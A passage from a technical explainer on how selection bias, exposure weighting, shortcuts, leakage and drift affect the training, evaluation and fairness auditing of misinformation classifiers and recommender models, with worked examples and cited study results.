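The average value of Y/θ is γ, so the expected weight is γ_i(1 − γ_j), as required. The proof also assumes that sharing one story is independent of sharing the other, because it multiplies their averages. Heavy users of the app are more likely to see both stories, and propensities that are the same for every user, like the ones in this study, can't account for that.

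The weights can also be negative. Suppose θ_i is 0.1 and θ_j is 0.5.

| What the user shared | Weight of the pair | Weight with negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Story i only | 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 | 10 |
| Both stories | 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 | 0 |
| Story j only, or neither | 0 | 0 |

When a pair has a negative weight, the model can lower its total loss by ranking that pair badly. Because ℓ has no upper limit, this can make training unstable. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a "non-negative" loss, which sets every negative term to zero, and accepted that this adds some bias.

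That bias is important here because the model again treats a missing share of a little-seen story as lack of interest, which is one of the mistakes the weights were meant to correct. A term is negative only if the user shared both stories and θ_j is below 1. Setting those terms to zero leaves a weight of 1/θ_i for every pair in which the user shared i but not j, and θ_j drops out of the formula. The expected weight is now γ_i(1 − θ_jγ_j). If 40% of users would share story j if they saw it, but only 10% see it, the factor in parentheses is 0.96 instead of 0.6.

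*Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of the recommender method that uses the same loss, calling the method "not really unbiased in practice". Its results also show why developers remove the negative terms. When ranking songs in the Yahoo! R3 dataset, the version that kept these terms and an ordinary unweighted pairwise loss both scored 0.104 on a standard ranking measure. The version that removed most of them scored 0.107.

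Their alternative multiplies each remaining weight by the probability that someone who didn't share story j is uninterested in it. In the example, that probability is 0.6 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.63, and multiplying by it restores the correct expected weight. The method scored 0.110, but it needs an estimate of γ_j from another model, so an error in that model would carry over. In a week-long test on a Tencent recommender, the method increased time spent in the app by 0.7% compared with an unweighted model and reduced views of the most popular items by 2.4%.

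### When propensities are only relative

Relative propensities are enough for many training methods, but not for the full pairwise loss. Suppose the estimated propensities in the table are all half the true ones, so θ_i is 0.05 and θ_j is 0.25. The weight for a user who shared only story i doubles from 10 to 20. For a user who shared both stories, the weight changes from −10 to 20 × (1 − 4) = −60, which is six times as large. Because the two weights change by different factors, training can produce a different model.

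At best, the propensities from Cheng and colleagues' popularity formula are correct relative to one another. Their non-negative loss avoids the scale problem, since halving every propensity doubles all the remaining weights, which only weakens the penalty on large parameters relative to the rest of the loss. But this loss is biased even when the propensities are correct, so a developer with relative propensities has to choose between accepting that bias and using a loss that is sensitive to the propensities' scale.

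### How large weights shrink the data

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular dataset, especially if a few cases have very large weights. The effective sample size measures this problem:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average about as precise as the weighted one, if errors vary by similar amounts in all groups.

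Suppose a dataset has 100 cases. Ninety-five had a propensity of 0.8, so each has a weight of 1.25. The other five had a propensity of 0.01, so each has a weight of 100. The weights add up to 618.75 and their squares to about 50,148, so the effective sample size is 618.75² ÷ 50,148, or about 7.6. The five cases have 81% of the total weight. If one of them has the wrong label, that label has 16% of the total weight in training.

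The problem is worse for the full pairwise loss because it divides by two propensities. If both stories have a propensity of 0.05 and a user shared both, the weight is 20 × (1 − 20) = −380. Stories that few users see need the largest corrections, which are also the least reliable.

### Clipping the weights

Clipping sets a minimum propensity, which limits the largest weight. The table applies several limits to the same 100 cases.

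| Largest weight allowed | Effective sample size | Share of weight on the five rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no clipping) | 7.6 | 81% |
| 20 | 22 | 46% |
| 10 | 44 | 30% |
| 1.25 (equal weights) | 100 | 5% |

The correct share is 81%, so every increase in precision here comes with more bias. But Schnabel and colleagues derived a limit on the model's error which suggests that overestimating small propensities can still help if it reduces variability by more than it adds bias.

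Zhu and colleagues compared clipped and unclipped weights on six recommendation datasets, using popularity as the propensity. The table shows four of them. Recall@20 is the share of a user's test items that the model places in its top 20.

| Recall@20 | No weights | Full weights | Clipped weights | Smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 9.5% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Gowalla (places visited) | 16.8% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.7% |
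| MovieLens films | 17.5% | 13.5% | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| Netflix films | 13.9% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 16.5% |

With matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation model, full weights gave much worse results than no weights on the two film datasets, and clipping the weights only partly reversed this. With a graph-based model, full weights improved results on Amazon and Gowalla but still worsened them on both film datasets. Schnabel and colleagues had found in their simulations that weights based on even poor propensity estimates did no worse than no weights, but this evidently doesn't hold for every dataset.

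The last column shows Zhu and colleagues' own method. It mixes each propensity with the average propensity, which pulls extreme weights towards the middle. Training begins with equal weights and gradually introduces the propensities, so the model learns general patterns before the correction takes full effect.

Developers at YouTube Music had less success. According to *Breaking the Loop* (2026), they calculated the weights from predicted click rates, then tried clipping the weights and dividing by the median prediction. Training was still unstable, so they never tested the weights on live users.

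### Self-normalised weights

Self-normalising divides the weighted sum of the errors by the sum of the weights instead of by the known total number of cases. Suppose a classifier is wrong about all 1,000 posts on a platform, and each post has a 10% chance of entering the test set and therefore a weight of 10. On average, 100 posts enter. If 120 enter, the ordinary weighted error rate is 120 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 120%, which is impossible. The self-normalised rate is 1,200 ÷ 1,200, or 100%.

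Self-normalising introduces a small bias, which was negligible in Schnabel and colleagues' tests. For one set of film predictions, it cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012. It also removes the effect of any scale factor common to all the weights.

However, self-normalisation mainly helps with evaluation. The sum of the weights doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so dividing the whole training loss by it doesn't change which model is best. Nor does it change the effective sample size, which depends only on the weights' relative sizes. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) accordingly uses a weighted pairwise loss for training and self-normalised weights for evaluation.

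### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model that predicts the first model's error on every pair, including the unobserved ones. The observed pairs then correct those predictions. Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, write the estimate as:

doubly robust loss = average of [ê + O × (e − ê) ÷ p̂]

Here ê is the predicted error and p̂ is the estimated propensity. If either is correct for every pair, the estimate is unbiased. In the table below, the true propensity is 0.1 and the model is wrong about 30% of all pairs. The last two columns show the average result each method would give.

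| Propensity used | Predicted error rate | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 30% (correct) | 15% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 15% | 27.5% |
| 0.02 | 25% | 150% | 50% |

In the third row, both inputs are wrong, but the estimate is off by only 2.5 percentage points. The bias is the product of the two models' errors, as *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (2026) also explains, so two small errors produce a much smaller one. In the last row, tiny propensities cause the correction to make the estimate worse. It is off by 20 points, while the second model's prediction alone would have been off by five.

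Li and colleagues also point out that the second model learns only from observed pairs and has to extrapolate to the rest, which may be quite different. They choose propensities that meet an extra constraint and then self-normalise the weights, which keeps the bias and variance bounded even when some propensities are tiny.

The larger obstacle for misinformation research is that the formula requires O. Zhu and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply directly to data consisting only of clicks or shares, because such data lack O. Researchers could use the method if a platform gave them exposure histories. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* describes another approach they could use: training on ordinary data and a small randomly exposed sample together, while keeping the two sets of estimated propensities and predicted errors close to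 each other.

### Predicting who shares false stories

Cheng and colleagues tested their loss on the fake stories in the two parts of FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact and GossipCop. They used 80% of the data for training and drew the test set from the rest. They trained two standard recommendation models, matrix factorisation and a neural network, without weights and with each of their three propensity formulas. The table shows Recall@20 averaged over five runs. Recall@20 here is the share of the fake stories in a user's test data that the model ranked in its top 20.

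| | No weights | Popularity | Followers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, matrix factorisation | 12.36% | 14.45% | 14.78% | 14.90% |
| PolitiFact, neural network | 9.59% | 10.42% | 10.29% | 10.20% |
| GossipCop, matrix factorisation | 13.31% | 14.92% | 14.97% | 15.72% |
| GossipCop, neural network | 5.87% | 7.59% | 8.99% | 8.36% |

Every weighted model beat its unweighted counterpart on this measure, but no formula was best in every case. The largest relative gain was 53%, for the neural network on GossipCop with the follower formula. The gains usually shrank for longer lists, and in one case weighting with the follower formula lowered the neural network's Recall@80 on PolitiFact from 36.33% to 34.87%.

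The choice of model mattered more than the weights. On both datasets, the best weighted neural network made worse predictions than matrix factorisation trained without weights, and so without any correction for exposure.

The content formula's good results are also hard to attribute to better exposure estimates. The network learns the propensities while the sharing model trains, and each pair's loss is divided by the propensity θ_i. With the non-negative loss as written, raising a propensity always lowers the total, so training pushes the propensities towards 1 whether or not anyone saw the stories. The formula might still help by giving less weight to stories whose sharers are hard to predict, but that would not correct for exposure.

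### What the test set measured

A convincing test would use stories that a platform had shown to users at random. Cheng and colleagues had no such data, so they resampled existing shares to make the test set as uniform as possible across users and stories. The resampled test set differs from the training data but doesn't reproduce random exposure.

In the earlier example, 4% of users share each of two stories. One reaches 10% of users and appeals to 40% of them, and the other reaches 40% and appeals to 10% of them. If a platform showed both to random users, the first would get four times as many shares. A test set that balances the stories gives them equal numbers of shares, so it removes a real difference in appeal.

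Such a test gives a higher score to a model that promotes stories with few shares, whether few people saw them or few people liked them. Popularity weights promote the same stories, so some of the measured gain could come from the similarity between the correction and the test. Zhu and colleagues' main tests have the same weakness because they also balance items by popularity. Schnabel and colleagues' tests on Yahoo and Coat are stronger evidence because they used randomly chosen items.

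*Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) calls data on every user's response to every item the gold standard for testing corrections, but notes that such data are unavailable in practice. Researchers usually use randomly exposed datasets instead, but these are small, partly because collecting them can hurt a platform's revenue.

The experiment also did not test whether the model could tell false stories from true ones, as a misinformation classifier must. Every story in it was fake, and the task was to predict which ones a user would share.

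Cheng and colleagues then used what the model had learned about each user to study which kinds of people share fake news. They measured susceptibility as the unweighted fraction of a user's shared stories that were fake, so a user who sees mostly fake stories can look susceptible even if they share true ones just as readily. Users who had liked more tweets appeared less susceptible in the PolitiFact data but more susceptible in the GossipCop data.

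### The same method applied to hate speech

*Analyzing User Characteristics of Hate Speech Spreaders on Social Media* (Geissler, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2023) reused the loss and all three propensity formulas. Its Twitter data contained 25,196 original posts and 65,920 reshares. Hateful posts were 4% of the originals but received a third of the reshares. The paper used matrix factorisation to predict which hateful posts a user would reshare.

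| | No weights | Popularity | Followers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | 19.35% | 18.02% | 19.48% | 19.23% |
| Recall@80 | 40.17% | 40.69% | 42.16% | 40.80% |

For the top 20, two of the three formulas did worse than no weights, and the gain from the third, the follower formula, was not statistically significant. Its gain for the top 80 was significant. These results are much weaker than those for fake news, possibly because the test set was not balanced. Geissler and colleagues describe varying the split between training and test data, but they don't mention balancing the test set. If the test set had the same popularity bias as the training data, a model that corrected the bias would score lower.

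Lowering the exponent in the popularity formula from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the weight of a post with 1% of the top post's reshares from 10 to 1.6. This change raised Recall@20 from 18.02% to 19.41%, so the popularity formula worked best for the top of the list when it changed the weights least.

In the last step, Geissler and colleagues predicted what share of each user's reshares was hate speech. Adding what the weighted models had learned about users reduced the typical error from 0.0866 to between 0.0863 and 0.0865, depending on the formula. Geissler and colleagues say these improvements confirm that the method is effective, but none of them was statistically significant.

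### Exposure weights in misinformation classifiers

Researchers are still developing the method for recommender systems. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026), for example, adapts it to models that use the order of a user's interactions. But no misinformation classifier from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been trained on data weighted by exposure.

The closest work uses other methods. *CausalMamba* (2025) cites Cheng and colleagues as earlier causal research, but its rumour classifier mainly combines the structure of a rumour's spread with its timing. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) reweights training data to reduce bias from particular news domains, but does not model who saw what.

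A developer could add exposure weights to a social-context classifier in at least two places. One is the information about users. In Karnam and colleagues' system, for example, this could mean weighting each reply by the inverse of its exposure propensity before the system learns a description of each user.

The other place to apply the weights is the graph that links articles. In Kim and colleagues' version, if a user who reposted two articles had an independent 10% chance of seeing each, that user's contribution to the link would rise from 1 to 100. With 80% chances, it would rise to only about 1.6. One user with 10% chances could therefore outweigh 60 users with 80% chances, and an error in either propensity would distort the link. The developer would probably have to clip these weights heavily, and would need labelled articles with known exposure to test whether weighting the graph improved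 classification.

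## What selection does to accuracy

Developers usually test a misinformation classifier on a random part of the dataset that also supplied its training data. The test posts have therefore passed through the same filters as the training posts, and the score measures only how well the classifier does on posts selected that way. Such a test also can't expose a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in one dataset but has little to do with truth. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) gives text length as an example. If the fake articles in a dataset are shorter, they are shorter in both parts of a random split, so a model that relies on length gets a high score.

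To see how selection affects accuracy, researchers have tested classifiers on cases unlike the training data, such as articles from new websites or posts by new users. Accuracy usually falls, but selection isn't the only possible reason. Another is drift, a change in the population over time, as when a pandemic brings new kinds of hoax. A third is label leakage, in which the data reveal the labels in a way that wouldn't happen in real use. For example, if the training set contains a copy of a test article, the model can get the label right by memorizing it, so removing the copy lowers the score without making the classifier worse.

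### Recognising the website

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, used articles from the NELA collection, where each article has the reliability rating of its website. They first split the articles into training and test data at random, then split them so that no website appeared in both. In a third experiment, they used the random split again but gave each website a random label. Half of the test articles had each label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

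| | Random split | New websites | Random split, random website labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based model, titles only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa (a language model), titles only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

The random labels carry no information about reliability, so the model can predict them only by recognising the website. It predicted 95.0% of them correctly. A score of 96.9% on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge reliability.

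The 80.4% on new websites is well above chance, so some of what the model learned carries over. But the result ranged from below 60% to above 90% across five random divisions of the websites. The model performed best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label, which suggests that it would perform worst on a new kind of unreliable site.

In FakeNewsNet, the shortcuts came partly from fact-checkers' choices. A simple model that used only the words in the titles was about 78% accurate, and BERT, which also used the article text, reached just 81%. The words most associated with unreliable news included "trump", "brad" and "pitt". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to fact-checking sites, which pick out sensational stories about celebrities. A classifier trained on such data could flag accurate stories about Brad Pitt. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024)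 later checked many datasets for words that predict the label too well and flagged twelve, six of short claims and six of longer texts.

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) used a larger benchmark to test changes in time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation separately. They confirmed that websites are a particular problem. Their model struggled especially with new classes of publisher and did worse on publishers with few articles in the data, but it had less difficulty than expected with the same publishers' articles from other years.

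### A benchmark with scores of 99%

Models routinely score above 98% on the ISOT corpus, a widely used collection of 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) investigated why. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

The real and fake articles in the corpus have no subjects in common, so a model given only the subject field classified every test article correctly. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles had exact copies in the training data.

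These are all forms of leakage, but removing them hardly affected the score. The measure here is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the subject field already excluded, deleting the name "Reuters" and the duplicates lowered F1 from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. The classifier could still tell Reuters from the other sites by clues spread throughout the writing, such as "said" and weekday names in Reuters copy and "video" and "featured image" on the other sites.

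Verma then tested models on later articles and on articles about new subjects. Fake articles were less common in both tests, which lowers F1 even if the model is just as good at telling fake from real. The "adjusted" columns correct for this by restoring the original mix of fake and real articles.

| Test articles | Share fake | Linear model, F1 | Linear model, adjusted F1 | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, adjusted F1 |
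|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Later | 11% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| New subjects | 12% | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

On new subjects, the linear model wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real articles, compared with 0.6% in the random test. Because real articles outnumbered fake ones by more than seven to one on the new subjects, about three in ten of the articles it flagged were real. The adjustment shows that most of the fall in its F1 came from the changed mix of real and fake articles, and the rest came from the model being worse at telling them apart.

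A more capable model can learn a shortcut more thoroughly. DistilBERT, a small language model, did better than the linear model on the random split but much worse on new subjects, where it classified almost every article as fake. Its F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles about the old subjects would have given its developers no warning of this.

The last test used LIAR, a separate collection of statements checked by PolitiFact. The three models Verma tried were all less accurate than simply calling every statement real, which is right 56% of the time. Part of this failure could be due to length, since the statements average 18 words and the articles average 415.

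### Posts by unfamiliar users

Social-context classifiers face a similar problem with users. Karnam and colleagues trained their system on Fakeddit posts up to March 2019 and tested it on posts from June to October. They grouped the test posts by how many of the users involved had appeared in the training data. The table shows the results for their GCN, one of three graph neural networks they tried. The text-only version uses the post and its comments but no information about who wrote them.

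| Users seen in training | Test posts | Share fake | Always answering "true" | Text only | With user information | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31,327 | 26% | 74% | 83% | 93% | 93% |
| Some, up to half | 63,915 | 21% | 79% | 78% | 89% | 89% |
| None | 21,397 | 41% | 59% | 66% | 63% | 72% |

User information raised accuracy by ten percentage points when most of a post's users appeared in the training data and lowered it by three when none did. With one of the other two networks, it lowered accuracy by three points, and with the other it made no difference. Most of the test posts (73%) had at most half their users in the training data.

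Missing user histories explain only part of the fall from 93% to 63%. The text-only version, which never used those histories, also fell by 17 points. Fake posts are more common in the last group, so a model that tends to predict "true" makes more mistakes there. Llama, a general-purpose language model not trained on Fakeddit, fell from 63% to 54% when given only the posts. If harder posts lowered the accuracy of both versions of the GCN by the same 17 points, the missing histories would account for roughly the other 13.

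A cleaner experiment would measure how far accuracy falls on posts by familiar users when a random selection of those users' histories is hidden. The posts and the mix of true and fake would stay the same, so the missing histories would have to cause any drop.

One likely reason user information can hurt accuracy is that the training data, by definition, contain no cold users. The model learns to rely on each author's 128 numbers and never learns to fall back on the text when those numbers are missing. At test time, the unrepaired version gives every cold user the average of all known users' numbers, which has the same form as real user data but contains no information specific to that person.

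Some patterns may reverse among unfamiliar users. Karnam and colleagues also tested PSGT, an earlier system, on the posts with no familiar users. When those posts had reply trees of more than ten items, PSGT was right only 14 to 17% of the time. Reversing its answers would have made it right more than 80% of the time, so it had probably learned a pattern in training that was reversed in these posts.

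### Borrowing from similar users

The repair gives each cold user the average of the numbers of people who wrote similar things. For the author of a post, the system finds the training posts with the most similar text (19 for the GCN) and averages their authors' numbers. For a commenter, it collects all the comments on the training posts most similar to the one under discussion. It then compares each collected comment, along with the earlier comments in its thread, to the new comment and averages the numbers of the 72 closest commenters. The same person can therefore get different numbers in different threads.

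On posts with no familiar users, this repair raised the GCN's accuracy from 63% to 72% and that of the other two networks by seven and eight points. The repaired networks also beat the text-only versions by five to seven points. But the repair infers the kind of user from the comment's text alone, so it will still be wrong about a cold user who behaves unlike others who write that way.

A classifier can use familiarity as a shortcut. In the GossipCop test data, 39% of stories were fake when more than half of their users were familiar, compared with 82% when some but no more than half were. Labeling the first group real and every other story fake would be right for 717 of the 1,094 stories, or 66%, without using any text. This fits the pattern described earlier, in which people who shared GossipCop's real stories posted far more of them and so had more chances to appear in the training data.

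### Labels that a user's habits reveal

Fakeddit also has a leakage problem, because every post takes its label from the Reddit community where it appeared. People tend to comment in the same few communities, so a user's numbers can reveal the community and therefore the label. Some of the 93% accuracy on familiar users may come from this leakage, which wouldn't help a platform judge individual posts. The repair could also benefit from it, since posts with similar text often come from the same community.

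Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent a simpler form of this leak by deleting revealing words such as "PsBattle" and "colorized" from the titles. But Zhou and colleagues found both words among the five strongest clues for their respective labels, so at least some of the data in use still contained them. Their simple word-based model scored 86.9%, slightly above the 86.4% reported for BERT.

Deleting words can't remove what a user's history reveals. Researchers could instead leave some communities out of the training data and test the classifier on them. A classifier that had only learned which communities are labelled fake would lose its advantage.

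### Information from the future

Kim and colleagues studied leakage through time. The usual test builds one graph from every repost in the dataset, so training can use links that readers created after the training period. For a stricter test, they put the articles in order of publication, trained on the first 70% and tested on the last 20%. The training graph contained only reposts made by the cut-off.

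Under the stricter test, F1 fell by up to 8.6 percentage points for four existing methods that use social graphs. The best of the four, DECOR, scored 84.7% on PolitiFact and 85.7% on GossipCop. DECOR adjusts links according to how many connections each article has, and that number changes as old articles attract new reposts.

This comparison changes several things at once. The stricter test removes future reposts, which corrects for leakage, but it also evaluates the model on later news, which introduces drift. It can change the mix of labels too, since the earliest part of the PolitiFact data is severely unbalanced. To isolate the effect of leakage, researchers could keep the articles in date order in both runs and change only whether the training graph includes later reposts.

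Even the stricter test lets the model use all the reposts up to the end of the test period when it classifies each test article, so the scores don't measure how well it would do in the first hours after publication.

### Early and late reposts

The same study found that users' tendency to repost almost only fake or almost only real news was stronger in their early reposts, made within 30 minutes of publication in the PolitiFact data and within five minutes in the GossipCop data. Late reposts were therefore more likely to link a fake article to a real one, which misleads a classifier that treats linked articles as similar.

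Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, because people with strong opinions react faster to news that supports them. The order in which users see a story could also explain it. An outlet's followers may see its stories first, and many may follow only one kind of outlet, while later readers find the stories in other ways. The data don't show when each user saw an article, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

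Their method, DAWN, uses the pattern to change the weights of the links. It sorts the reposts behind each link into four groups, according to whether the repost was early and whether the user usually reposts early. A small neural network turns the four counts into a weight between 0 and 1. During training, it compares links between articles with the same label and links between articles with different labels:

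penalty = max(0, margin − (weight of same-label link − weight of different-label link))

With a margin of 0.1, weights of 0.6 and 0.3 incur no penalty, while weights of 0.4 and 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.2. The network therefore learns to give less weight to links that probably join fake news to real news. In the PolitiFact graph, same-label links' share of the total weight rose from 72% to 82%. In the stricter test, DAWN reached an F1 of 89.8% on PolitiFact and 93.0% on GossipCop.

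The four counts contain information about both timing and how many reposts support each link. When the researchers replaced the counts with proportions, F1 fell to 76.1% on PolitiFact and 89.2% on GossipCop. Part of DAWN's advantage therefore seems to depend on the volume of engagement, which varies with exposure.

Volume may also help classifiers that use propagation trees. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, found that randomly rewiring the trees left accuracy on GossipCop above 90%. Over 75% of the items were attached directly to the original article, so the trees had little structure for a model to learn from. When they shuffled the features of the items between trees, two models' accuracy fell to chance, but two others still reached about 80%. Karn and Jensen suspect that these two were using the size or density of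 the trees. If so, a change in how widely a platform shows posts could change how these models classify articles.

### Corrections that don't need exposure estimates

The exposure weights described earlier require information that misinformation datasets usually lack. Two other methods work with the articles, labels and reply trees that researchers already have.

*Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* (2020) looks for words that indicate fake news regardless of topic. The propensity is the probability that an article contains a particular word, given the article's other words. The method pairs each article that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar propensity. It then tests whether the label still differs within the pairs, and keeps the words with the strongest remaining association with the label.

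Suppose a dataset has 200 political articles, of which 60% are fake, and 200 celebrity articles, of which 20% are fake. The word "senator" appears in 100 of the political articles and ten of the celebrity ones, and is equally common in fake and true articles within each topic. Overall, 56% of the articles with the word are fake, compared with 34% of those without it. If the method pairs each article that contains the word with one on the same topic that doesn't, both halves of the matched sample are 56% fake, and the word no longer predicts whether an article is fake.

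The researchers trained on PolitiFact and tested on GossipCop, then did the reverse. Matching raised the AUC (0.5 is chance) from 0.56 to 0.68 in one direction and from 0.63 to 0.67 in the other. The top words for PolitiFact included "trump", "obama" and "senator" without matching, and "confirmed", "nightmare" and "inside" with it.

The comparison favors the method, because the baseline selected words by how many articles contained them, without using the labels. A fairer baseline would test each word's association with the label without matching. Matching also corrects only for differences that appear in the text. GossipCop's real stories all came from one outlet, and matching doesn't account for this, so words typical of that outlet could still be selected.

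FNDCD, the method in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, changes the weight of whole training examples. It assumes that some examples mainly reflect a particular event or topic and would mislead the model elsewhere. It estimates the probability that an example is useful as:

weight = πa ÷ (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the share of examples the developer assumes to be useful, a is the probability the model assigns to the example's label and reply links, and b is their probability under a random reference model. With a π of 0.7 and, for illustration, a b of 0.5, an example that fits well (a = 0.9) gets a weight of 0.81, while a poor fit (a = 0.1) gets 0.32. The method alternates between updating these weights and training the model.

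The researchers trained FNDCD on general news from one platform and tested it on COVID-19 news from another, in a different language.

| | Twitter to Weibo | Weibo to Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "fake" | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Best earlier method | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| FNDCD | 75.4% | 69.3% |

FNDCD's gain is substantial, because none of the earlier methods beat a rule that labeled every story fake. But its results on true stories were mixed. On the Twitter test, its F1 for true stories was 0.51, below the 0.59 of an ordinary RoBERTa model. The developer also has to choose π, and a poor choice lowers accuracy.

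FNDCD's weights can also work against a correction for selection. An unusual example may fit badly because it is misleading, or because the dataset contains few examples of its kind. FNDCD would reduce its weight in both cases, whereas inverse propensity weighting would increase it if selection had made the example rare. FNDCD may therefore help with a new topic but do little for the kinds of post that the filters removed.

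### Telling selection, drift and leakage apart

Studies disagree about how much accuracy classifiers lose on later data. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Verma found much loss on later articles, but *It's about Time* (2023) found that splitting by date rather than at random caused substantial drops on four collections of rumours. One possible reason is that such collections can contain many posts about the same rumour. A random split puts some of these posts in training and others in the test, while a split by date mostly keeps them together. The drop could then occur because the classifier has seen fewer of the test rumours in training, even if rumours in general had not changed.

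*Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) describes training a model on posts about all rumours except one, then testing it on posts about that one. If the other rumours come from the same period, a drop in accuracy is due to the unfamiliar rumour, not the passage of time.

To measure all three effects, a developer would first remove leakage by deleting duplicates, later engagement and fields that reveal the label. The developer would then test the same classifier on four sets of posts. The figures below are invented.

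| Test posts | Same months as the training data | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in the same way as the training data | 90% | 86% |
| Random sample of the platform's posts | 75% | 71% |

If the score was 96% before the developer removed the leakage, leakage had added six points. Selection inflates the score by another 15 points (the difference between the rows), and drift lowers it by four (the difference between the columns). The bottom row measures drift more cleanly because it uses a random sample, whereas fact-checkers may change how they choose posts. The developer would also need to report accuracy for true and false posts separately, or adjust for the share of each, as Verma did.

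The experiments in this section compare one selected group of cases with another, such as familiar and unfamiliar users on Fakeddit. They show that accuracy depends on selection, but they don't measure how accurate a classifier would be on a whole platform.

Filling in that row takes many reviews because a small random sample contains few false posts. Fact-checkers can review fewer posts if the classifier first runs on a random sample of, say, 100,000. If it flags 2,000, they could review half of those and 2% of the other 98,000, or 2,960 posts in all. Each flagged post they review then counts twice, and each unflagged one counts 50 times. The estimate of missed false posts would still be rough, because each one they found would count as 50.

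## What selection does to fairness between groups

A classifier that is 90% accurate overall may still make most of its mistakes on posts from one group, such as a political camp, language community or ethnic minority. Developers look for differences between groups by comparing two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of true posts that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of false posts that it misses. Selection can distort both rates by different amounts for different groups.

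### Who each error harms

In *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) distinguish between a post's author, its readers, the people it is about, and those who provide evidence about it, such as users who report it. Wrongly flagging a post mainly harms its author, who loses credibility and perhaps an audience, although readers may also lose access to accurate information. Failing to flag a false post harms its readers and the people it is about. In one case, rumours on WhatsApp led a mob to kill people it wrongly believed to be dangerous.

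A group's interests as authors and as readers can conflict. Neumann and colleagues cite reports that Facebook, accused of bias against conservatives, relaxed its standards for some conservative sources. That would protect conservative authors from wrong flags but expose conservative readers to more misinformation. An audit that groups posts only by author would miss the effect on readers. To measure it, auditors would need to know who saw each post, which engagement logs often don't record.

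Selection can also disadvantage people who report posts. If a platform acts only on claims that many users report, a small community may be unable to get a hoax about itself checked. Professional fact-checking is uneven across regions too. Neumann and colleagues counted 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 19 in Asia.

### An audit that finds no gap

Suppose two groups each write 1,000 true posts. Users report 500 of the first group's posts and 100 of the second's. In both groups, the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the reported posts and 5% of the others.

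| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported posts | 500 | 100 |
| Reported posts wrongly flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Unreported posts wrongly flagged | 25 | 45 |
| False positive rate among reported posts | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate among all true posts | 12.5% | 6.5% |

The classifier wrongly flags the first group's true posts almost twice as often as the second group's. But an auditor with selective labels, which here cover only reported posts, would find a rate of 20% in both groups and conclude that the classifier treats them equally.

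Fact-checkers could find the gap by reviewing a random sample of each group's unreported posts. Comparing false negative rates this way would take a much larger sample, because false posts are rare.

### Why a fairness correction can leave a gap

A common correction uses a different threshold for each group. The classifier estimates the probability that each post is true and flags the post if that estimate is below its group's threshold. The developer chooses thresholds that give the groups the same false positive rate on the labelled data.

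Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out what this correction does when the labelled data are selected. For each group, let Δ be the amount by which selection inflates the false positive rate:

Δ = rate in the selected data − rate in the whole population

If the correction makes the rates in the selected data equal, the gap that remains in the population is:

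first group's rate − second group's rate = Δ for the second group − Δ for the first group

In the example, Δ is 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 percentage points for the first group and 20 − 6.5 = 13.5 for the second. A gap of six points remains between the groups, although a developer looking at the reported posts would see nothing to correct. The correction works for the whole population only if Δ is the same for both groups at the chosen thresholds.

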